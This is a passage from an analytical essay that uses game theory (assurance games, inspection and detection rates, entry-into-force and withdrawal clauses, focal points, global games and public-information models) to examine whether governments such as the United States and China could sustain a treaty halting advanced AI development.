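| Shared upside | R rises from 10 to 12 | 0.33 |
| Low advantage | T falls from 6 to 4 | 0.33 |
| Low exposure | S rises from 0 to 2 | 0.20 |
| Shared downside | P falls from 3 to 1 | 0.20 |

In this example, protecting a government from the consequences of restraining alone reduces the confidence it needs by more than adding the same amount to the benefits of cooperation. This fits Jervis's view that fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind conflicts between states that would rather have peace. He pointed out that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does.

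People can disagree about how bad it would be to restrain alone. Jervis describes the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates warned that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed on how likely the Soviet Union was to build the bomb and still recommended opposite policies, because they disagreed about S.

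Askell and colleagues add that trust and payoffs affect each other. If a change in payoffs makes restraint more attractive to a rival, the rival is more likely to show restraint, and a government that knows this has reason to be more confident in the rival. Similarly, if one company visibly loses trust in another, the other has a reason to lose trust in return. They therefore advise against "unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric about AI development", which could become self-fulfilling.

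The paper acknowledges that its model is too simple in several ways. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, neglect safety without meaning to, and misread each other's conduct, especially when an agreement is vague about what counts as a breach. Treaty drafters face the same problems, and inspections can solve only some of them.

### When several states must all restrain

A two-country model understates the difficulty if other countries could also build dangerous AI. Suppose six states could build it, and each is better off restraining itself only if the other five all do the same. With the same payoffs, a government must believe there is at least a 0.43 probability that all five will restrain themselves. If it thinks each will decide independently, it must put the probability for each at about 0.84 or higher, because 0.84 to the fifth power is roughly 0.43.

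Small changes in confidence then have large effects. If a government thinks each of the other five has a 0.90 chance of restraining, the chance that all five restrain is 0.59, so it restrains. If it thinks each has a 0.80 chance, the chance that all five restrain is 0.33, so it races. Doubt about one country can also be enough to make a government race. If it gives four of the others a 0.95 chance of restraining and the fifth 0.50, the chance that all five restrain is 0.41, just below the threshold.

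Assuming that the five countries act independently may be too pessimistic, because countries often follow one another. If the five were certain to act alike, a confidence of 0.43 in any one of them would be enough. But what makes them act alike may also make them fail together, and a gloomy forecast about the whole agreement would lower a government's confidence in all five at once.

A treaty can reduce the number of countries that have to be trusted. Scher and colleagues propose to start with the United States and China. They expect the two countries' combined influence to bring in nearly all other states and restrain any that refuse. Their plan depends on this pressure, because they estimate that if the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If the pressure worked, Washington's and Beijing's confidence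 in each other would matter far more than their confidence in anyone else.

### What inspections do to the threshold

Suppose two governments face the original payoffs, and a treaty's inspectors detect a violation with probability 0.8. If they detect one, the other government starts racing too, early enough that both end up with P, the payoff for mutual racing. This threat is believable because a government whose rival is racing does better by racing than by holding back.

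A government that shows restraint while its rival cheats now gets 3 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so S rises from 0 to 2.4. A government that cheats while its rival shows restraint gets 3 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, so T falls from 6 to 3.6. R and P stay the same. The new threshold is 0.6/7, or about 0.09.

The same fall in confidence, from 0.50 to 0.35, no longer changes the government's choice. At 0.35 it still expects about 5.1 from restraint and only 3.2 from racing. It would do better to race only if it were more than 90% sure that its rival would cheat. Even poor inspections that caught one violation in five would have been enough in this case, because the threshold would be 0.34, slightly below the government's reduced confidence of 0.35. For the six states, the good inspections would lower the trust each needs in every other from 0.84 to about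 0.61.

Inspections can also change which game the governments are in. Suppose T is 12 instead of 6, so that racing alone is better than mutual restraint and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With detection at 0.8, the expected payoff from cheating falls to 4.8, below the 10 from mutual restraint, so restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. Any detection rate above about 0.22 would have this effect. A government could therefore accept the case for racing described earlier and still sign a treaty with inspections. The exception is a government in deadlock, because inspections don't make mutual restraint better than mutual racing.

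A state can reach a detection rate of 0.8 by combining several weak methods. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors at data centres, national intelligence agencies, records of chip sales, monitoring of electricity use, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. If three independent methods each had a 0.4 chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 0.78. The methods might not be independent, however, since a state that is good at hiding a project from spies may also be good at silencing its staff.

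Detected violations have to lead to penalties. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation. People generally regard the nuclear power industry's scheme as more successful than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties. The United States and China have no such regulator over them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, describes a possible substitute in which signatories collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop another's development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume it will exist. Without it, he expects the main penalty for cheating to be a loss of reputation.

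Inspectors can also accuse a government that has kept its word. Suppose that when both sides restrain, there is a one in five chance that a false alarm sends them back to racing. R falls from 10 to 8.6, and the threshold rises only from 0.09 to 0.11. Signing is still worthwhile, but one time in five the agreement would collapse even though nobody had broken it. Accusations are common in arms control. Finke notes that the United States and Russia have each accused the other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, after alleging American non-compliance.

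### Joining together or not at all

Inspections help a government whose rival has joined a treaty and might cheat. A government may also fear that its rival will never join, and treaties often address this with an entry-into-force clause, which sets out who must ratify before the obligations begin.

Suppose a treaty on AI binds nobody until both the United States and China have ratified it. If only one ratifies, neither is bound and both get P, so the government that ratified loses nothing by going first. If p is now the probability that the other government will ratify and both will then comply, a government expects 10p + 3(1 − p) from ratifying and 3 from refusing. Ratifying is better for any p above zero. The clause also removes the temptation to stay out while the other side restrains itself, because a government that stays out releases its rival too.

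The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, has a strict clause of this kind. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 named states with nuclear power or research reactors have ratified it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force. NTI, an American security organisation, lists 178 ratifications on its page *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, last updated in April 2026, but they do not include all of the 44.

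The clause protected those 178 states from being bound while important nuclear powers stayed out, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. If each had independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10%. A text for the treaty's 2025 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), regretted that there had been "no tangible progress" since 2023 towards ratification by the remaining nuclear-weapon states. It also urged governments to maintain their existing moratoria on testing. Some restraint has therefore been possible without the treaty in force, though the text stressed that a moratorium is less permanent and not legally binding in the same way.

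A treaty on AI could name far fewer states, but pessimism could still delay it. Negotiating and ratifying take political effort, which is wasted if the treaty never takes effect. If that effort counts as a loss of 1 on the scale used here, ratifying is worthwhile only when p is above 1/7, or about 0.14. A government might put p below that if every expert has told it that its rival will never ratify. It would be giving up on the treaty rather than acting out of fear, much like Merton's student who worries instead of studying.

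Delay also does more harm with AI than with nuclear tests. While the parties wait, both can keep racing, and Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread and become harder to track. Once the treaty takes effect, its entry-into-force clause no longer protects either side, and each government again has to judge whether the other will comply.

### Small steps

Governments can also divide a large commitment into small stages. Jervis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, explains that each side can then check at every stage whether the other has cooperated, and that a betrayal at any one stage does the victim little harm.

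Suppose the two governments divide their agreement into ten equal steps, each with payoffs one tenth as large. Each step on its own has the same threshold as the whole agreement, 0.43, because dividing all four payoffs by ten leaves their ratios unchanged. Dividing the agreement helps because each government can stop cooperating if the other breaches it. Assume each government sees what the other did after every step, and that a breach leads both to race for the rest of the period.

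- If a government restrains at the first step and its rival races, it gets 0 for that step and 0.3 for each of the other nine, or 2.7 in all. It would have got 3 by racing from the start, so its trust has cost it 0.3.
- If it races at the first step and its rival restrains, it gets 0.6 and then 2.7, or 3.3 in all. It would have got 10 if both had kept to the agreement.

The threshold for taking the first step is 0.3/7, or about 0.04. Even using two steps instead of one would halve the original threshold, to 0.21.

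Askell and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers become more open with each other gradually, which they think works best. Scher and colleagues' proposal includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building and ends with the full halt. They argue that arms control has usually developed this way, and that governments could take the early steps before they have the political will for the later ones.

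Some stages of an AI agreement would be riskier than others, though. A government risks little by publishing safety tests and a great deal by placing its AI chips under foreign inspection. If most of the risk comes at the last stage, the government will face nearly the same decision there as it would have faced without stages. Its rival will have kept the earlier promises, but if those promises required little sacrifice, a rival that planned to cheat would have kept them too. The earlier stages would help a government tell the two kinds of rival apart only if they required sacrifices that a cheater would be unwilling to make.

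### The right to leave

A government may worry less about signing a treaty if it knows it can withdraw. The test-ban treaty lets a party withdraw when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme national interests, according to NTI. Finke found similar wording in START, the 1991 treaty reducing American and Soviet nuclear forces, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. START required six months' notice. A right to withdraw raises the payoff S, because a government that finds itself restraining alone does not have to do so for long.

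The rival has the same right, however. A short notice period keeps a government from being trapped in a failed agreement but gives it little warning if the rival decides to leave. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time it finished. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile in a survey of 86 international agreements that he cites.

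The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. It has no end date and requires twelve months' notice, during which the other parties check that the departing country will not be able to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues worry that one withdrawal could set off others. Finke worries mainly about a competitor outside the agreement, and says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if there were no such competitor.

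A government can be fully confident in its treaty partner and still withdraw. The United States used its right to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Those threats came from outside the treaty, as in Finke's example, so Russian compliance would not have removed them.

If an agreement has an end date, the expectation that it will lapse could also help to make it lapse, even if both sides have complied until then. Finke suggests that the limits on AI should last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But he warns that if AI developers were confident that a fixed-term agreement would lapse, they could spend its last years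 preparing to expand. Each government would see the other's companies preparing and would have more reason to let the agreement lapse.

### Late detection and secret work

The low threshold of 0.09 depended on a government being able to return to an equal race after catching its rival cheating. With AI, it might be too far behind. Suppose inspectors still detect 80% of violations, but so late that the cheater keeps part of its lead and gets 5 after detection, while the victim gets 1 instead of 3. S is then 0.8 and T is 5.2, so the threshold rises to 0.31. If detection came too late to recover anything, the threshold would go back to 0.43, even if inspectors eventually exposed every violation.

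Jervis found the same difference between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to control events in other countries before they became threats. A government that thinks a few months' lead in AI could be decisive is in Austria's position. Good inspectors would reassure it only if they could catch a cheater before it gained such a lead.

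The time available to respond to a violation depends partly on what the treaty leaves in place. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their AI chips and run existing systems on them. They admit that a country that openly broke the agreement might then be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The stricter treaty would give everyone more time, but it would lower R by taking away much of the benefit of present-day AI.

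Undetected cheating is a separate problem, because neither a signature nor an entry-into-force clause prevents secret work. Finke recalls that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities can undermine pacing between firms for the same reason. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to locate existing chips instead of relying on governments to declare them, because they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

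Inspectors' work would also become harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a secret project could get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the computing, and a data centre once too small to matter would have become dangerous. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as the use of chips.

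If those restrictions became less effective, the detection rate would fall and the threshold would rise again. In the two-country example with a prompt response, the threshold would pass 0.35 once inspectors caught fewer than about 18% of violations. A loss of confidence that would have been harmless when the treaty began could then end it. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might someday have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

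## Focal points, common knowledge and the weight of public statements

The payoffs and the terms of a treaty determine how much confidence a government needs in its rival to cooperate. Its actual confidence depends on what it has heard and what it thinks its rival has heard. News that reaches both governments openly can therefore change their behaviour more than the same news delivered to each in secret.

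### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City on a known date, with no agreed place or hour and no way to communicate. Thousands of places would have worked if both people had chosen the same one. More than half of those he asked, many of whom lived in New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another puzzle, two people would win a prize if they named the same side of a coin. Heads got 36 votes and tails 6, so two respondents picked at random would have matched about three times in four.

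A focal point is an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. Noon is no better than eleven o'clock as a time to meet, but it stands out, and everyone knows it stands out to others too.

Schelling used focal points to explain how enemies can limit a war without negotiating. Two armies might both refrain from using poison gas, because "none" is a simple limit that each can expect the other to recognise. A rule that allowed some gas would leave them guessing how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, two governments could more easily converge on a complete halt to training more powerful AI than on a particular limit on computing power, at least until a treaty set one.

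Mutual restraint is a natural candidate for the focal point of an assurance game because both sides prefer it, but mutual racing can also become focal. If officials, journalists and experts in both countries have said for years that a race is inevitable, each government may expect the other to treat racing as the obvious course.

### Common knowledge

Suppose a secret study finds that inspectors could reliably detect hidden data centres, and separate spies deliver copies to Washington and Beijing. Both governments now know that inspections would work, but neither knows that the other knows. American officials may still worry that China expects a treaty to fail and will therefore race. If they later discover that Beijing has the study, they may wonder whether Beijing realises that Washington has it too.

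Publishing the study at a press conference, with both delegations in the room, would remove all these doubts at once. The finding would become common knowledge, meaning that everyone would know it, everyone would know that everyone knew it, and so on. A study that found inspections useless would also become common knowledge if published this way, and each government would then have to consider how the other would react.

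Advertisers pay extra to create common knowledge among buyers. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes research by Michael Chwe on the Super Bowl, the American football final, where advertising costs far more per viewer than on programmes with smaller audiences. Someone who sees a computer advertised during the Super Bowl knows that millions of other possible buyers have just seen it too. Chwe guessed in advance which products people would want more if others were buying them, such as the Apple Macintosh and beer, and which they would buy regardless, such as batteries. He found that the sellers who paid the premium were those with products of the first kind. The test is indirect, but audience size alone does not easily explain the difference between beer and batteries.

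### A game in which the facts decide

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found that expectations alone must decide between the two equilibria of an assurance game only if the players know the payoffs exactly and this is common knowledge, which is an unrealistic assumption. In a global game, each player has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs.

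Morris and Shin explain the result with an example about investment, which also works for restraint. A government that races gets 0. A government that restrains gets θ if its rival restrains too, and θ − 1 if its rival races. The number θ stands for how attractive restraint is, so it would be higher if racing were more dangerous or if inspections worked better. The confidence threshold in this game is 1 − θ. If both governments know θ exactly, there are three cases:

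- above 1, restraint pays even if the rival races, so both restrain;
- below 0, racing pays even if the rival restrains, so both race (this is a deadlock);
- between 0 and 1, both restraining and both racing are equilibria.

Now suppose that each government makes its own estimate of θ, with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors are independent, and neither government sees the other's estimate. A government's expected payoff from restraint is then its estimate of θ minus the probability that its rival will race. The range in which the outcome seems open closes step by step:

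1. A government whose estimate is below 0 races, because it expects to lose from restraint even if its rival is certain to restrain.
2. Both governments know this. A government with an estimate of 0.10 sees a 24% chance that its rival's estimate is below 0, so it expects at most 0.10 − 0.24 from restraint, which is negative. It races, and so does any government with an estimate below about 0.15.
3. Both governments can work that out as well. Since a rival with an estimate below 0.15 will race, a government needs an estimate of about 0.25 before it can consider restraint. Repeating the argument raises the limit to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.40, and it keeps approaching 0.5.
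4. The same argument works from the other end. A government whose estimate is above 1 restrains whatever its rival does, which makes restraint safe for a government at 0.85, then at 0.75, and so on down towards 0.5.

Only one pattern of behaviour survives, in which each government restrains if its estimate of θ is above one half and races if it is below. The cutoff is the same however small the errors are, so when they are tiny, both governments in effect switch from racing to restraint at θ = 1/2.

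In this game no outcome is purely self-fulfilling. If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both governments race, although mutual restraint would give them 0.4 each instead of nothing. Each races because it expects the other to, but that expectation is no longer arbitrary in Biggs's sense, because given the value of θ neither could reasonably have expected anything else. An expert who called the race inevitable would be right in this case without having caused it, but would be wrong if θ were 0.6. Experts could change the outcome only by giving governments information about θ, while negotiators could change it by raising θ, for instance with better inspections.

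Carlsson and van Damme proved more generally that, in games with two players and two choices, the players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors vanish. With the invented payoffs used earlier, both governments would restrain when T is 6 and race when T is 8.

The reasoning depends on extreme cases that may never occur. Each government must think it possible that θ is below 0 or above 1, and that its rival might therefore race or restrain itself whatever the other side does. This seems realistic for AI, because published opinion on what governments want ranges from deadlock to a belief that racing is suicidal. A small doubt of this kind affects each government's reasoning in all the intermediate cases. Morris and Shin note that van Damme linked this to Schelling's analysis of surprise attack, in which each side may strike because it fears that the other is afraid and about to strike.

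Ministers do not reason through endless rounds of elimination, but Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler rule gives the same answer. The minister estimates θ, assumes that the rival is equally likely to take either action, and chooses the better action on that assumption.

Larger errors can cause mismatches. If θ is 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, each government has an 84% chance of an estimate above one half. Both restrain about 71% of the time, but about 27% of the time one restrains while the other, having underestimated θ, races.

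Private estimates have this effect because even good ones never produce common knowledge. Suppose both governments estimate θ at 0.7. Each is more than 90% sure that θ is above 0, where mutual restraint beats mutual racing. Each is also more than 90% sure that the other is 90% sure. A formula from Morris and Shin implies that this continues for four levels and fails at the fifth. Both governments still choose restraint, because 0.7 is above the threshold of one half. Restraint in this game doesn't require common knowledge, but without common knowledge neither government can rely on an expectation that the facts don't support.

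### When public information brings both outcomes back

If both governments also read a published assessment of θ, each combines it with its own private estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. Each knows that the other has read the same assessment, which makes the other's thinking easier to predict.

Morris and Shin derive how accurate a published assessment must be to bring back several equilibria. If the errors in governments' private information have a standard deviation of 0.1, the assessment is accurate enough when its error has a standard deviation below about 0.17. A published assessment can therefore bring back several equilibria even if it is less accurate than what each government already knows.

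Suppose that the published assessment puts θ at 0.5 and that its error has a standard deviation of 0.15. In one equilibrium, a government races only if its combined estimate is below about 0.07. In another, it races whenever that estimate is below about 0.93. For almost any estimate between 0 and 1, its choice again depends on which pattern it expects its rival to follow. At this level of accuracy, there is more than one equilibrium only when the published figure is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range there is just one, as before. A more accurate assessment would widen the range.

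When public and private information both improve, the result depends on how fast each improves relative to the other. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, showed that the equilibria of the exactly known game return if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private variance. In the example, if private errors fell tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, the public error below which several equilibria return would fall only about threefold, from 0.17 to 0.05. Secret intelligence therefore has to improve much faster than public information if the facts alone are to decide the outcome.

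Where several equilibria exist, a public statement can matter even if it contains no information about θ. Economists call such signals sunspots, after the idea that people might coordinate on something irrelevant that everyone can see. If a famous expert announces that the treaty is doomed and gives no new reason, governments learn nothing about inspections or the dangers of AI. They may still treat the announcement as a focal point, each racing because it expects the others to respond by racing. The expert's doubt would then be fully self-fulfilling, because an optimistic announcement could have produced restraint under the same conditions.

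A public statement can also have a large effect when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the published assessment is less accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the facts and the assessment together determine a single outcome. If the assessment puts θ at 0.5, a government restrains when its private estimate is above 0.5. If the assessment puts θ at 0.4, the government restrains only when its private estimate is above about 0.82.

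Very little of this change comes from the evidence in the assessment. A government that still required a combined estimate of 0.5 would need a private estimate of only 0.525 to make up for the worse public figure. The rest of the increase, from 0.525 to 0.82, comes from each government knowing that its rival has read the same bad news and become more cautious, and that the rival expects the same of it. The total effect is more than twelve times the effect of the evidence alone. Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier. It is largest just before several equilibria appear, and when the public and private figures agree on a value near one half. A published doubt would therefore do the most damage to two governments that were already close to indifferent.

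### How much weight a public statement gets

Governments can also hold back to varying degrees. Morris and Shin (2002) studied choices of this kind in *Social Value of Public Information*. They were inspired by John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

In their model, many people each choose a number, and each wants to be close to both the truth and the average choice of the others. The coordination motive r, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on matching the others, and 1 − r is the weight on matching the truth. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, written α for the public signal and β for the private signals. These symbols are unrelated to the growth rates in Fudenberg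 and Koh's model.

Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β). In the model's only equilibrium, people give it more:

weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.75, the weight is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The evidence alone warrants 0.5.

To see where the extra weight comes from, suppose people are choosing how cautious to be with AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. The public signal is 40 and one person's private signal is 60. If the signals are equally precise, her best estimate of the truth is 50. The others have also seen the 40 but not her 60. She expects their private signals to average 50, her own estimate of the truth, so she expects their estimates to average 45. She also expects them to predict that everyone else's estimates will average 42.5. Each further step of this reasoning gives a figure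 closer to 40. Because she wants to match people who reason the same way, she chooses 44 instead of 50.

She isn't making a mistake or being gullible about the public source. Even if everyone privately considered a published report too pessimistic, they could all act largely as if they believed it. Both governments could respond the same way to a gloomy forecast that they each dismiss.

### When public information does harm

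People who follow the public signal so closely also copy its errors. Mistakes in private signals tend to cancel out across a large population, but a mistake in the public signal shifts everyone's choices in the same direction. Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can therefore make people worse off on average, if social welfare depends on how close their choices are to the truth.

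In their formulas, if private precision is 1 and r is 0.75, the harm, measured as the average squared distance between choices and the truth, is 1.00 with no public signal. A public signal one eighth as precise as the private ones raises it to 1.33. The harm returns to 1.00 when the public signal is half as precise as the private ones, and falls to 0.68 when they are equally precise.

In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, the economist Svensson (2006) argued that the model therefore favours openness. Greater public precision is good "except in very special circumstances", and a public signal as precise as the private ones is better than none. For any value of r, more public precision does harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as the private ones, so its typical error is at least 2.8 times as large. In their reply, also titled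 *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong welcomed the comment for opening a debate about the size of the effect.

James and Lawler (2007) defended the original warning. They found that a central bank should never disclose its information if it can also act on it directly. Outside experts on AI can't act directly on what they know, since they have no policy of their own to adjust.

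Public commentary on a rival's intentions might well be noisy enough to meet the condition. Governments have intelligence agencies that watch their rivals, and a scholar without secret information could easily make errors three times as large. But on technical questions, such as whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, outside experts may know as much as officials do.

The model also assumes that matching others has no value for society as a whole, because one person's gain from it is another's loss. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) show that the effect of better public information depends on this assumption. They compare how strongly people want to coordinate with how strongly they should, given everyone's interests. In the Keynesian competition, people want to coordinate too much, so better public information can hurt.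 When firms invest in a new industry and each firm's investment makes the others' more profitable, the firms want to coordinate too little. Better public information then always helps, even if total investment becomes more volatile.

An agreement on AI looks more like the investment case, since each government gains when the other holds back. This favours clear public information, so a precise warning about a treaty's weaknesses could help both sides.

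Angeletos and Pavan also describe situations in which people would choose badly even if they knew all the facts. More information, public or private, can then make things worse, and this can happen with restraint. Suppose that the true θ is 0.3 but both governments think it is 0.6. They both restrain and get 0.3 each. If an accurate public study corrected the mistake and removed all doubt, they could both race and get nothing, though they could also still both restrain. An expert's doubt can therefore be correct and still leave both governments worse off.

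### An experiment with public and private signals

Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, tested the 2002 model on 108 people in Lyon, most of them students. The participants played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, the computer drew an unknown number and gave every participant two hints about it, one private and one seen by the whole group.

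In each round, participants first estimated the unknown number and earned more the closer they came. They then chose a second number and were penalized for its distance from both the unknown number and the average choice of the others in their group. In twelve of the groups, distance from the others' average made up 85% of the penalty, so r was 0.85. The private hint was always within 10 of the unknown number, and the accuracy of the public hint varied. The table gives the average weight on the public hint in those twelve groups.

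| Largest error in the public hint | Estimate: warranted by the evidence | Estimate: observed | Matching others: predicted | Matching others: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

When the two hints were equally accurate, people estimated almost perfectly, giving the public hint half the weight. When they had to match one another, they raised its weight to 0.75. The effect that Morris and Shin predicted was therefore real, but weaker than in theory. The observed weight was close to 0.71, which a participant would choose if they expected the others to report their best estimates. Most people seem to have thought only one step ahead about the others.

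The bottom row is more worrying. The public hint was much less accurate than the private one and deserved a weight of 0.09, but people gave it 0.36 even when they were only estimating the number and had no reason to match anyone else. When they also had to match the others, they gave it 0.61, well above the theoretical prediction. Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that misjudging the accuracy of information influenced behaviour more than the wish to coordinate did. They cite an earlier experiment by Dale and Morgan in which people also gave too much weight to inaccurate public signals.

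If officials behave like these participants, weak public evidence about a rival could influence them more than the theory predicts. But the participants had no expert staff and could earn at most about 36 euros from their decisions. They also had to choose a number between the two hints, so they could not ignore both. Unlike any government, they knew exactly how large the error in each hint could be.

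### How two governments differ from these players

Morris and Shin's 2002 model and the work of Angeletos and Pavan assume many small players, none of whom can influence the average. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, each government has to predict only the other's choice. The θ game does allow for two players, since its cutoff is the same for two as for thousands. But all these models leave out that two governments can ask each other questions, negotiate inspections, or take a small first step and wait for a response. A president's speech is a public signal that also reveals something about what the president's own government may do.

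Two governments might try to solve the problem by telling each other their private estimates. Morris and Shin explain when this would work, using a version of the θ game in which each player also gains or loses a little when the other restrains, regardless of its own choice. A government that gains from its rival's restraint, as a competitor in AI probably would, wants the rival to hold back even if it plans to race itself. Both governments then have a reason to exaggerate how attractive restraint is, so neither can fully believe the other. An outside expert may lack this motive, although some have interests of their own.

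If more countries have to take part, their sizes matter. Morris and Shin describe a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones. Even when everyone's information is almost exact, the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed. The same could be true of an agreement that needs the two leading AI powers and several smaller states.

Treaty politics also offers few signals, and nobody knows how precise they are. Investors see thousands of economic announcements and can learn how reliable each source is, but there has never been a treaty to halt advanced AI, so no expert has a record of predicting how one would fare. Experts also read the same documents and one another's work. If ten of them doubt a treaty because of the same leaked memo, they provide little more evidence than one would, but a government that counted them separately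 would treat their agreement as strong confirmation.

A published doubt may not be a public signal in the sense used here. Anyone can read the Chatham House report, but it works like the published assessment in the θ game only if officials in both Washington and Beijing have read it and each side knows that the other has. A speech at a summit that both leaders attend would easily meet that condition, but an article in a specialist journal probably would not.

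Private intelligence is the most important difference. In the 2002 model, if r is 0.75 and the private signals are nine times as precise as the public one, the weight on the public signal falls from 0.8 to 0.31. This is still three times the weight that its relative precision justifies, but a government with good intelligence would be much harder to influence than the participants in Lyon.

Public statements still matter when governments have good intelligence. In the θ game, if the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the published assessment's error has one of 0.1, a government would give the assessment only about 1% of the weight in its own estimate of θ. Yet if the assessment put θ at one third, the government would restrain only if its estimate was above about 0.57, instead of 0.5. This is because it would expect its rival's estimate to be slightly lower than its own,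 even though it would have almost no doubt about θ itself.

Intelligence agencies can also learn things that the private signals in these models don't include. They may observe the rival building a data centre, or intercept messages that show how its leaders reacted to a report. A government with such a source would not have to guess whether its rival believed the experts. Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know*, find that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. This suggests that two rivals would each try to find out what the other reads and whom it trusts, including which outside experts. But agencies can learn mostly about the present. Intercepted messages and satellite photographs reveal little about whether a rival's next leader would keep a treaty signed today, and on that question officials may have no better evidence than the experts do.

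## Whether a third party's words can change what rivals do

In Morris and Shin's models, public signals come from a source with no stake in the outcome. Many people who comment on a rivalry have a stake, and both rivals may know it. In a theory developed by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, such a person can, under certain conditions, cause a conflict just by talking, without any power to act. In laboratory experiments, a third party's words also change what people do, but apparently for a different reason.

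### A game of greed and fear

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes two leaders who each choose a dovish action (here, restraint) or a hawkish one (racing). The table shows what a leader gets.

| | Rival is dovish | Rival is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is dovish | 0 | −d |
| Leader is hawkish | μ − c | −c |

Here d is the harm from being dovish when the other leader is hawkish, and μ is the gain from being hawkish when the other is dovish. Baliga and Sjöström call these the motives of fear and greed. The downside of being hawkish, whether in money, risk or conscience, is c. Both leaders know d and μ, but each knows only their own c.

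Suppose that fear is stronger than greed, so d is larger than μ. Against a dovish rival, being hawkish pays if μ − c is above 0, which means c is below μ. Against a hawkish rival, it pays if −c is above −d, which means c is below d. There are therefore three types of leader:

- if c is below μ, the leader is always hawkish;
- if c is above d, the leader is always dovish;
- if c is between μ and d, the leader does whatever they expect the rival to do.

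Leaders of the last type are in an assurance game. They will be dovish if they think the chance that the rival will be dovish is at least (d − c)/(d − μ). If μ = 20 and d = 60, this threshold is 25% for a leader whose cost c is 50 and 75% for a leader whose cost is 30.

### The fear spiral

Suppose each leader's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Then one leader in five is always hawkish, two in five are always dovish, and the remaining two in five do whatever they expect their rival to do.

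A leader with a cost of 25 would like to match a dovish rival, but there is at least a 20% chance that the rival is always hawkish. Being dovish would then cost 12 on average and being hawkish only 9, so this leader is hawkish too, as is every leader with a cost below 28. Since leaders can work this out about each other, the chance of meeting a hawk is at least 28%, which raises the limit to about 31. Repeating the reasoning raises it to 32.5 and then closer and closer to 33.3. Baliga and Sjöström call this a fear spiral. Similar reasoning, starting from the leaders who are always dovish, reassures everyone with a cost above 33.3 enough to be dovish. In the only equilibrium, a third of leaders are hawkish, although only a fifth would be if they were sure of a dovish rival.

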